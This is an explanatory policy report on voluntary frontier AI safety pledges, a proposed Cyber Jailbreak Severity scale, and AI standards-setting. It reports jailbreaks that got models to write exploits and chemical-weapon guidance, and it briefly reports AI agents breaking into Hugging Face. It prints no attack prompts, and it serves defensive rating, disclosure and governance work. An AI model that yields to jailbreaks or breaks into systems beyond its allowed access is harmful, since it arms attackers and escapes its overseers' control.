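Companies promised more in some respects in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed at first and four joined later, including companies from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Europe. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

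The newer Joint Commitment has no counterpart to that last promise, but it is stronger on outside checks. The Seoul signatories agreed to be open about how they carried out their commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information, but they only had to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in assessing risk.

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are more general than either. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them over two months of negotiations. LaCasse reports that developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Other principles concern the environment, prudence, fairness and human dignity. King Charles acknowledged that the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

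| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, later 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI |
| Main duties | Publish a framework with risk thresholds; hold back a model if its risk stays too high | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an external audit and a board committee | Follow ten principles, including human control and honest, transparent models |
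| Checks | Public reporting, with exceptions; outside involvement optional | Auditor that the company chooses, reporting to a board committee | None reported |
| Consequences of a breach | None specified | None specified | Unclear |

The Dumfries House Principles give outsiders little to check, because it would be much harder to show that a company had failed to be prudent than that it had failed to hire an auditor. Even the principle of human control, which is among the clearest, lets each signatory decide how much freedom to give AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. The principles may still influence how companies think, and Microsoft, which stayed out of the American pledge, has signed them.

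### Which promises companies have kept

The Seoul commitments have the longest record. All twelve developers that METR listed as having published a framework by December 2025 were Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Several others, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published theirs shortly before or during the Paris summit, which suggests that a public deadline helped. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its framework in August 2025.

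The other eight signatories were not on METR's list: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline.

All twenty companies had promised to hold back a model in the extreme case, a harder commitment than publishing a document. Only nine of the twelve frameworks on METR's list had conditions for halting deployment, so fewer than half of the signatories had written down when they would do so. Anthropic and several other signatories have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause. The joint pledge evidently did not stop companies from retreating on their most demanding commitment, even though one of its main attractions was that it spread the burden among them.

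The earlier voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 produced similarly uneven results. Researchers later scored the companies on what they had disclosed. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum did best, each scoring at least 60%. But the average score across all the companies for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven scored zero. A zero means that the public had no way to confirm that the company had kept its promise. It does not prove poor security, because a company might protect its weights well without disclosing how.

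The Joint Commitment originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December 2026, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to hold" a meeting of the independent board committee by then.

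In early December the companies were still agreeing on when to hire auditors, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. An auditor may arrive a month before the company has settled the minimum standards for its controls, so thorough results are unlikely before February. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate.

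The audits would probably change Google more than Anthropic, which already has some outside checks. If Google's new auditor examines its models and safeguards in depth, that would be a substantial improvement, even if the public learns little about the findings.

### Whether voluntary pledges are enough

One advantage of voluntary arrangements is speed. Six competitors agreed on the Joint Commitment in about a week, while Congress is still deadlocked over AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus was hard to reach. If Congress had turned those proposals into detailed rules, companies might now be spending money to comply with outdated requirements.

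Developers also know their models better than any official does. Trump made this point when he said it was hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. His vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

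In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Joint Commitment "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. But he adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Supporters of mandatory rules can reply that an agreement signed quickly may still be slow to provide protection. The companies gave themselves three months to hire an auditor and set no deadline for the results. A law also need not go out of date as fast as the House proposals did. It could require independent testing before release and let a technical body choose the tests and revise them as models change. The government would not have to match the developers' expertise in every respect, either. CAISI already tests frontier models, and a law could require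 the auditors that companies hire to report to a regulator as well as to the board.

The main argument for compulsion, however, is about incentives. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the risks. In his view, competition drives developers to make unsafe decisions, and the American public bears the consequences. A voluntary pledge leaves the final decision with the companies under this pressure.

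Events at OpenAI show how the pressure might work. According to Duball's summary of a New York Times report, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal monitoring team would not necessarily have helped, since employees had already raised concerns. Under the Joint Commitment, the internal team and the auditor would address this problem by reporting directly to a board committee. But directors also have a duty to shareholders, so the committee might accept a risk that the public would not.

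Both companies and their critics have called for mandatory rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation did so in August 2026, as did Britain's House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in its November report, *Guardrails for growth*. Microsoft called for required government testing in December, so its absence from the White House pledge does not mean it opposes outside scrutiny. The same month, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates urged Congress to pass a law enforced by a standalone AI regulator, as LaCasse reports.

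Opponents of such rules worry that only large companies could afford to comply. That is a good reason to limit the strictest duties to the developers of the most capable models. But self-regulation can favour large companies too. In August, the biggest developers discussed the government's review framework at the White House while smaller ones complained that they could not read it.

Existing law also gives companies some reason to be careful. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in under a California computer fraud law, and Anthropic warned investors of possible "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Supporters of voluntary arrangements can argue that the courts will punish the worst conduct without new rules. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, and Anthropic's warning was partly about uncertainty over which laws apply. A company that cannot predict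 its liability may take too few precautions or spend money on the wrong ones.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is a compromise between a pledge and detailed regulation. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still decides most of what its framework contains, so its requirements can be adapted to new technology about as quickly as the company itself adapts. However, the law addresses broken promises much better than weak ones, since a company with a vague framework has little to violate. The penalty is also small for companies that spend billions on their models.

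National laws may also slow careful developers at home while rivals abroad carry on. Voluntary pledges can in principle cross borders more easily, and three Chinese companies, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments. But none of the three was among the twelve developers on METR's list, and the commitments included no way to enforce them. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for global cooperation on governing AI a few days before companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, which suggests that he did not expect voluntary principles to be enough.

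Much of the disagreement is about what should happen when an auditor finds that a model's safeguards are inadequate. Under the Joint Commitment, the auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. No one has to disclose the finding outside the company, and the model can stay in service in the meantime. Under a mandatory regime, a regulator could also learn of the finding and order the company to wait. How much this matters depends on how often boards would continue against an auditor's advice, and there is no evidence on that yet because the audits are new.

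The signatories acknowledge in their text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Trump still opposes federal legislation, but Democrats will lead the Congress that meets in January 2027, and lawmakers expect to debate AI safety again. By then the first deadlines under the Joint Commitment will have passed, and Congress will at least be able to see which companies have hired an auditor.

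## A shared scale for rating jailbreaks

Auditors, outside researchers and government agencies that find a hole in a model's safeguards have to tell the company how serious it is. Developers cannot close every hole. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Companies therefore have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and until recently they had no common measure of severity.

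That caused problems the same month. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, and gotten the model to identify software flaws and write code that exploited them. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic then tested several less capable models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that they could do the same. The government was worried about what the jailbroken model could do, while Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added little to what attackers already had.

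On 30 June Anthropic proposed a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. It then released a fuller draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

### What the scale is for

A developer can use a severity scale to decide which reported jailbreaks to fix first. If the scale is shared, companies and governments can also use it to describe risks in the same way. Anthropic wrote that no agreed framework for this existed and that it wanted both sides to be able to discuss each jailbreak "in consistent terms". Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, and with a common rating the developers receiving them would know which ones are urgent.

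Getting past a safeguard means little by itself. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Some jailbreaks only unlock requests within this margin, which Anthropic would have been happy to answer, while others unlock whole classes of harmful behaviour.

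Scales for ordinary software may not separate such cases well. The best known, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three similar methods to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks. The scores hardly varied from one type of attack to another. They combined assessments from three language models, so human experts might have found larger differences.

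The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to jailbreaks that get a model to help with a biological weapon, however dangerous they are.

### The four axes

The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, already give an attacker as much | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
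| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works only on narrow targets (zero if it works on a single vulnerability) | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

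Capability gain is how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, so the rater has to know about existing tools such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. The score also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model reports a hundred possible flaws in a program and only three are real, the score goes down because the attacker still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace to pick out those three.

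Breadth matters because an attacker can repeat a broad technique against many victims. Many attacks also take several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to work for every step.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization can be confused because both involve skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a novice. Ease of weaponization is about the attacker's skill at using language models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level exploits only after a week of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Ease is rated as if the attacker already knows the technique, and discoverability covers how they might learn it.

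The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the last two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real-world problem. If the first two scores are high and the last two are low, the developer has a serious weakness but probably some time to fix it. If the scores are reversed, many people can use the jailbreak but gain little from it.

### From four scores to one level

The rating then takes four steps:

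1. The rater scores capability gain, for which the maximum is 4. If the score is zero, the process ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "Informational".
2. Otherwise, the rater scores the other three axes and adds up all four scores.
3. The sum determines a provisional level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4).
4. The rater may raise this level but may not lower it.

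Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one (4 × 4 × 4), so a developer should handle a critical report before a dozen low ones.

It makes sense to rate a jailbreak CJS-0 whenever it scores zero for capability gain, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities is harmless even if everyone knows it. But this rule makes the rating depend heavily on one judgement. A famous jailbreak that works at the first attempt on every kind of task is CJS-0 if the rater gives it a zero for capability gain, but if the rater gives it a one, its high scores on the other three axes count towards the rating.

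Anthropic lists three reasons for raising a jailbreak's level. The jailbreak may have produced something that requires a response by itself, such as a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The developer may be unable to fix the problem soon. Or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with other unfixed weaknesses.

Since the provisional level is a floor, a developer cannot lower the rating of an embarrassing result at the last step, although it can still score the axes too leniently. But if the formula overestimates a jailbreak's severity, the rater has to leave the level too high, and the developer may respond by tightening its classifiers and refusing more legitimate requests from defenders.

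### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. *Log4shell*, a paper on the flaw, explains that an attacker could send Log4j a specially written string and make the server run any code the attacker chose. The flaw became public on 9 December 2021. Within three days the security company Check Point had counted 830,000 attempts to exploit it, according to ITPro's *Log4Shell*.

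Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking an AI model in December 2021 and getting it to discover this flaw. It assumes no other tool or model could have found the flaw at the time, so the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe.

Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Log4Shell is now well known and scanners routinely detect it, so the jailbreak gives the attacker zero capability gain. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating differs because other available tools have improved.

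Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021) reported that Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. This does not conflict with the CJS rating, because CVSS rates the flaw and CJS rates what an attacker gains from the jailbreak. A server left unpatched since 2021 is still highly vulnerable, but attackers don't need a jailbroken model to exploit it.

### Ratings that expire

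A CJS level therefore needs a date, and preferably a list of the tools the rater compared the model with, so that readers can tell whether it still applies. Some levels may become outdated quickly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its unusual hacking ability, but OpenAI soon publicly released a model with comparable ability. A jailbreak of Mythos could then have lost much of its capability gain without Anthropic fixing anything.

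A jailbreak's level can also rise. One that a researcher reports in confidence scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score the day someone posts the technique online. A developer that had put the report at the bottom of its list would then have to move it up, so it makes sense to rate open reports again whenever a technique leaks or a strong new model comes out.

The moving baseline is a bigger problem when governments want to know the overall level of danger. Every jailbreak in a series could get a low rating even though the small gains add up to a large one. The same can happen with the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this "baselining challenge" an open question.

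A moving baseline is right for deciding what to fix first, since a developer achieves little by fixing a jailbreak if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it measures the total danger poorly. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 that OpenAI uses for biology, would measure that better. Raters could score each jailbreak against both baselines.

Anthropic's description of capability gain is also ambiguous about what counts as an available tool. If one technique jailbreaks two rival models that have similar abilities and normally refuse to write exploits, each developer could say that the jailbreak adds little because attackers can already get the same help from the other company's model. But attackers can get that help only by using the same jailbreak. The sensible solution is to compare the jailbroken model with what other models do while their safeguards are working, unless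 a way around those safeguards is already public and still works.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications included no paper on rating jailbreaks. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three axes of the CJS draft.

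Four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members were already working on the CJS scale. The important additions would be OpenAI, whose models compete most directly with Anthropic's, and Meta. But members would not have to use a scale the Forum proposed. The best evidence of adoption would be a developer other than Anthropic publishing the rating of a jailbreak in one of its own models, with the reasons for it.

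### Whether adding the scores makes sense

Adding scores looks like a mistake because risk factors usually multiply. If a jailbreak does twice as much damage per use and three times as many people use it, the total damage is six times as great.

Adding the scores works, however, if each point multiplies the danger by a constant. Suppose that every point on every axis triples the danger. Two points for capability gain and two for breadth then multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. The scores add up to four, and tripling four times also gives 81. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition in the same way, and Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". The rule about zero also fits, because a capability gain of zero multiplied by any amount of breadth or publicity is still zero.

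The flaw is the assumption that a point is worth the same on every axis. When a secret technique becomes public, the number of people who could use it might grow a thousandfold, while one more point for capability gain might only double what each of them can do. Adding the scores treats these changes as equal, so a powerful jailbreak that almost nobody can find might get the same level as a weak one that everybody knows, though they call for different responses.

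CVSS v4.0 bases its scores on expert comparisons instead of simple addition. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), its developers sorted 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare them. They used the answers to rank the groups from least to most severe, then converted the ranking into scores. This method allows a combination to be rated as more severe than its individual ratings would suggest. It would also take much less work for jailbreaks, because four axes scored from 0 to 4 would give only 625 combinations, and 125 of those would automatically be CJS-0 because capability gain was zero.

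Anthropic could reasonably defend a simple sum in a first draft, since anyone can apply it and raters can correct the worst underestimates by raising the level. But if raters have to raise levels often, the level will depend more on who is rating than on the formula.

### What the axes leave out

In the CJS draft, breadth refers to the number of tasks or targets a technique works on, and none of the four axes counts how many models it affects. An earlier scale from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which helps decide which jailbreaks qualify for a bounty, counts the models and vendors affected. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) includes transferability among the factors to weigh before publishing details, along with severity, scalability and how easily a developer can patch the weakness. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, a repair by one company protects only its own customers.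 That seems a good reason to add a fifth axis, or at least to let the number of affected models raise a jailbreak's level.

The scale also ignores where the model is running. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a disaster in an AI agent that can change a company's production systems by itself. Anthropic cannot know how every customer uses its models, so customers would have to adjust the rating for their own systems. Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, because most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores for theirs.

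The scale also omits whether attackers are already using the technique. Research cited by Resilient Cyber found that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, partly because severe flaws often go unexploited. Ease of weaponization and discoverability help predict whether attackers will use a jailbreak, but a developer can often check directly, because it runs the model on its own servers and can search its records for the technique. A rating could easily include the result of that search.

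### Whether two raters would agree

Anthropic did not publish a test of whether different people would give the same jailbreak the same level. If two raters gave the same score on each of the four axes half the time, and their disagreements on different axes were unrelated, they would match on all four one time in sixteen.

The two raters would agree on the final level more often, because differences can cancel out and several sums can lead to the same level. But that agreement could be misleading, since one rater might consider a jailbreak powerful but obscure while the other considers it weak but widely known.

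Publishing the four scores with the level would expose such disagreements. FIRST, the association of security teams that owns CVSS, requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score for a software flaw to also publish the individual ratings behind it. With the same rule for jailbreaks, the government and Anthropic could have seen in June that they mainly disagreed about capability gain, and then tested other models to find out who was right.

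Measurements could also replace some of the raters' judgement. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, tried to jailbreak four frontier models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to do so reliably. Raters could score ease of weaponization with a similar estimate of the money or hours needed. They could score breadth by the share of a fixed set of test tasks on which the technique works. Capability gain would remain difficult to measure because it depends on what skilled attackers can already do, which they do not publish.

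### Who should judge

Developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this arrangement gives developers a reason to understate severity. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, and a written record of a serious weakness might help someone who later sues them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and reports that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for repairs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after sending xAI (now SpaceXAI) a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

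Researchers may also be biased, because their reputations, and sometimes their bounties, depend on how serious their discoveries seem. They may exaggerate the severity of a jailbreak that a developer would play down, so letting them set the level would bias ratings upward instead of downward.

Developers have a stronger case for making the first assessment. They can test the model with and without its safeguards, check whether anyone has used the technique, and estimate how long a repair will take. They can do this within hours and without telling more people how the jailbreak works. These advantages don't show that a developer should also make the final decision when the person who reported the jailbreak disagrees.

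The June dispute shows why outsiders might be wary. Anthropic argued in its defence that the jailbreak reported by Amazon researchers gave attackers nothing new, and the scale it drafted afterwards rates all such jailbreaks CJS-0. The rule is still a good one, and Amazon is among the companies working on the draft. But a government has good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to decide whether a jailbreak gives attackers any new capability.

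Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other dangers. They also propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. The company's leaders would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and the company would include the override in published statistics. These requirements could discourage the company from habitually underrating jailbreaks, even though the expert could not compel it to accept a decision.

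In the longer term they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them by the same criteria, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies. It would keep the details secret for a limited time while developers fixed the problems. The CERT Coordination Center, based at an American software research institute, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, though it still depends on developers choosing to take part.

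Confidentiality rules affect whether anyone can publicly challenge a rating. Anthropic lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with the company. Its bounty programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak, even a fixed one, without Anthropic's consent. Participants who think Anthropic has underrated a jailbreak can therefore eventually say so publicly if it is a cyber jailbreak, but perhaps never if it is a chemical or biological one.

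The cyber programme is unpaid. If Anthropic began to pay according to CJS level, a researcher could earn more by leaking a technique before reporting it, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability. Payments should therefore not depend on discoverability.

Resilient Cyber would prefer the scale to be maintained by an organisation with a wider membership than the companies whose models are being rated, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that also covers problems other than jailbreaks, such as tampering with training data. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, but so are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies. The Frontier Model Forum can bring in more developers than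 Anthropic could alone, but the companies being rated still run it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI, much like those they already set for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Each level would require certain safeguards, which independent examiners would check. Because the levels would rate the danger of a model, examiners would still need a way to judge how badly a particular jailbreak had undermined those safeguards.

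The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December could provide a partial check much sooner. An auditor could have its own experts rate a sample of a company's closed jailbreak reports without seeing the company's ratings, then compare the two. If the company's ratings were consistently lower, the board committee would have evidence that the company's staff were underrating jailbreaks. The Joint Commitment does not require such a test, but a company that wanted others to trust its ratings could ask for one.

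## How a voluntary framework differs from an adopted technical standard

Anthropic and its partners can rewrite the CJS scale at any time, and no developer has to use it. CVSS started in much the same position but gradually became a technical standard, meaning a specification that a recognised standards body has adopted through a set procedure.

Technical standards are usually voluntary too. No law requires a developer to follow ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, just as no law required Anthropic to write its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. But a company that follows a standard cannot change it alone, and outsiders can usually tell whether it has complied.

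### How a standard comes about

The best-known standards body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national bodies such as Britain's BSI. It writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An ISO standard goes through seven steps:

1. Proposal: the members of the relevant committee have three months to vote on a proposed standard. According to ISO, a simple majority must approve it, and at least five members must actively support it and nominate experts.
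2. Committee: the experts form a working group. Many work for companies that will use the standard, while others come from universities, governments and consumer groups.
3. Drafts: the group writes a text and revises it until the committee broadly agrees.
4. Comment: national bodies circulate the draft at home, collect comments and vote.
5. Final vote: all ISO members have eight weeks to vote on the finished text, according to IMSM, a consultancy that helps companies adopt ISO standards.
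6. Publication: ISO makes editorial corrections and puts the standard on sale.
7. Revision: members review the standard at least every five years and decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

Developing a standard usually takes about three years, according to IMSM. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes the similar stages that other standards bodies follow.

Much of that time goes into reaching consensus, which for ISO means that no important group still opposes the text on a substantial point. A consumer group with a good argument can therefore delay a draft that large companies want, and a company can likewise delay a rule it dislikes.

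Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* divides the European process into six steps. The process begins when the European Commission formally asks one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard to support a particular law. Under EU law, the result is called a harmonised standard. Commission officials then compare the finished text with the law and, if they are satisfied, publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has no legal effect until they do.

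### Conformity assessment and the law

Conformity assessment shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard. A laboratory can test a product, an inspector can visit a site, or a certification body can examine the evidence and issue a certificate. A company can also assess itself and sign a declaration, which is cheaper but less convincing. Certifiers, like the auditors in the Joint Commitment, have a conflict of interest because they are paid by the companies they check. National accreditation bodies reduce this conflict by checking the certifiers, and can withdraw accreditation from those that are too lenient.

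The strictest way for a law to use a standard is to make it compulsory, as many building codes do with rules for electrical wiring. The EU normally sets goals in the law and leaves the technical details to standards. A company that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity". This means public authorities must prove that the company has not complied, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. A company may ignore the standard, but then it must show in some other way that it meets the law.

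Standards can also affect who checks a system. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of certain biometric systems may assess them itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess them. For most other high-risk uses, such as hiring, self-assessment is enough. A standard therefore does not guarantee an independent assessment.

### The two compared

| Feature | Company framework | Adopted technical standard |
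|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | The company's staff and anyone it chooses to consult | Experts nominated by national bodies, with a chance for others to comment |
| How the text is adopted | The company's leaders approve it | A committee reaches consensus and members vote |
| Who can change it, and how fast | The company, within days if it wants | The committee, usually over a year or more |
| Whether its requirements can be tested | Sometimes, but many depend on the company's judgement | Usually, since different assessors should reach the same result |
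| Who checks | The company and any outsiders it admits | The company, a customer or an accredited certifier |
| Legal effect | None unless a law requires the company to follow it | None unless a law or contract refers to it |

Joint pledges and shared scales fall in between, because the signatories can change the text together without outside approval, although none can change it alone.

Standard-setting is less open in practice than the table suggests. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated JTC 21, the committee writing the EU's AI standards. The European Commission responded by citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the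 membership list leaves out professional affiliations and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing them. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, while the Commission acknowledges that consumer groups and trade unions struggle with the length and cost of the process.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more transparent. Even so, outsiders have more influence over a European standard than over a company framework. Anyone can comment on the draft, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object after the Commission has cited the standard.

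The Commission also has a checklist for whether a standard is testable. Its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and make compliance objectively verifiable. Anthropic's recommendation that a developer make "a strong argument" for its safeguards would not meet these criteria. But nobody yet has a reproducible test of whether a model's safeguards would withstand every determined attacker. If a committee had to standardise capability thresholds today, it might choose a measure that is easy to apply but a poor indicator of the danger.

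### ISO/IEC 42001 and American guidance

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. A certificate shows that an organisation has a working system for assigning responsibilities, assessing the risks and effects of its AI systems, keeping records and correcting problems. Certificates normally last three years, with a check each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one.

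The standard sets no thresholds for how well a model may write exploits, or do anything else, before its developer must strengthen safeguards or withhold it. One certified company could restrict a model with dangerous hacking abilities while another released a similar model to everyone, and both could keep their certificates if they had managed the decision properly. The certificate applies to the organisation, so customers should not treat it as a safety rating for a model.

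Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is even less formal. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups risk management activities into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST consulted widely on the text, but companies can choose which parts to use, and there is no official certificate for following it. CAISI, part of NIST, writes more specialised guidance. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it drafted guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, with a second draft in January 2025.

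Guidance like this can still have legal effect. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence against some claims if they substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

### The European standards

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system. It decided against this because of "foundational differences" over what risk means. In ISO's vocabulary, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a lost contract counts. The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which a company could neglect while managing risks to its own objectives very well.

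CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. Companies that follow the standard can now claim a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

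Most of the other standards for the Act are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026. The catalogue lists forecast publication dates of January 2027 for CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, and May 2027 for its logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*.

All of these standards support the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and no harmonised standard covers them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to try out a code of practice first, which could leave developers without legal certainty until at least 2030.

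### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted that code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

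Under Article 55 of the Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, developers may use a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only meeting the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The code, also on that site, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and the Commission can still decide that a signatory has not demonstrated compliance.

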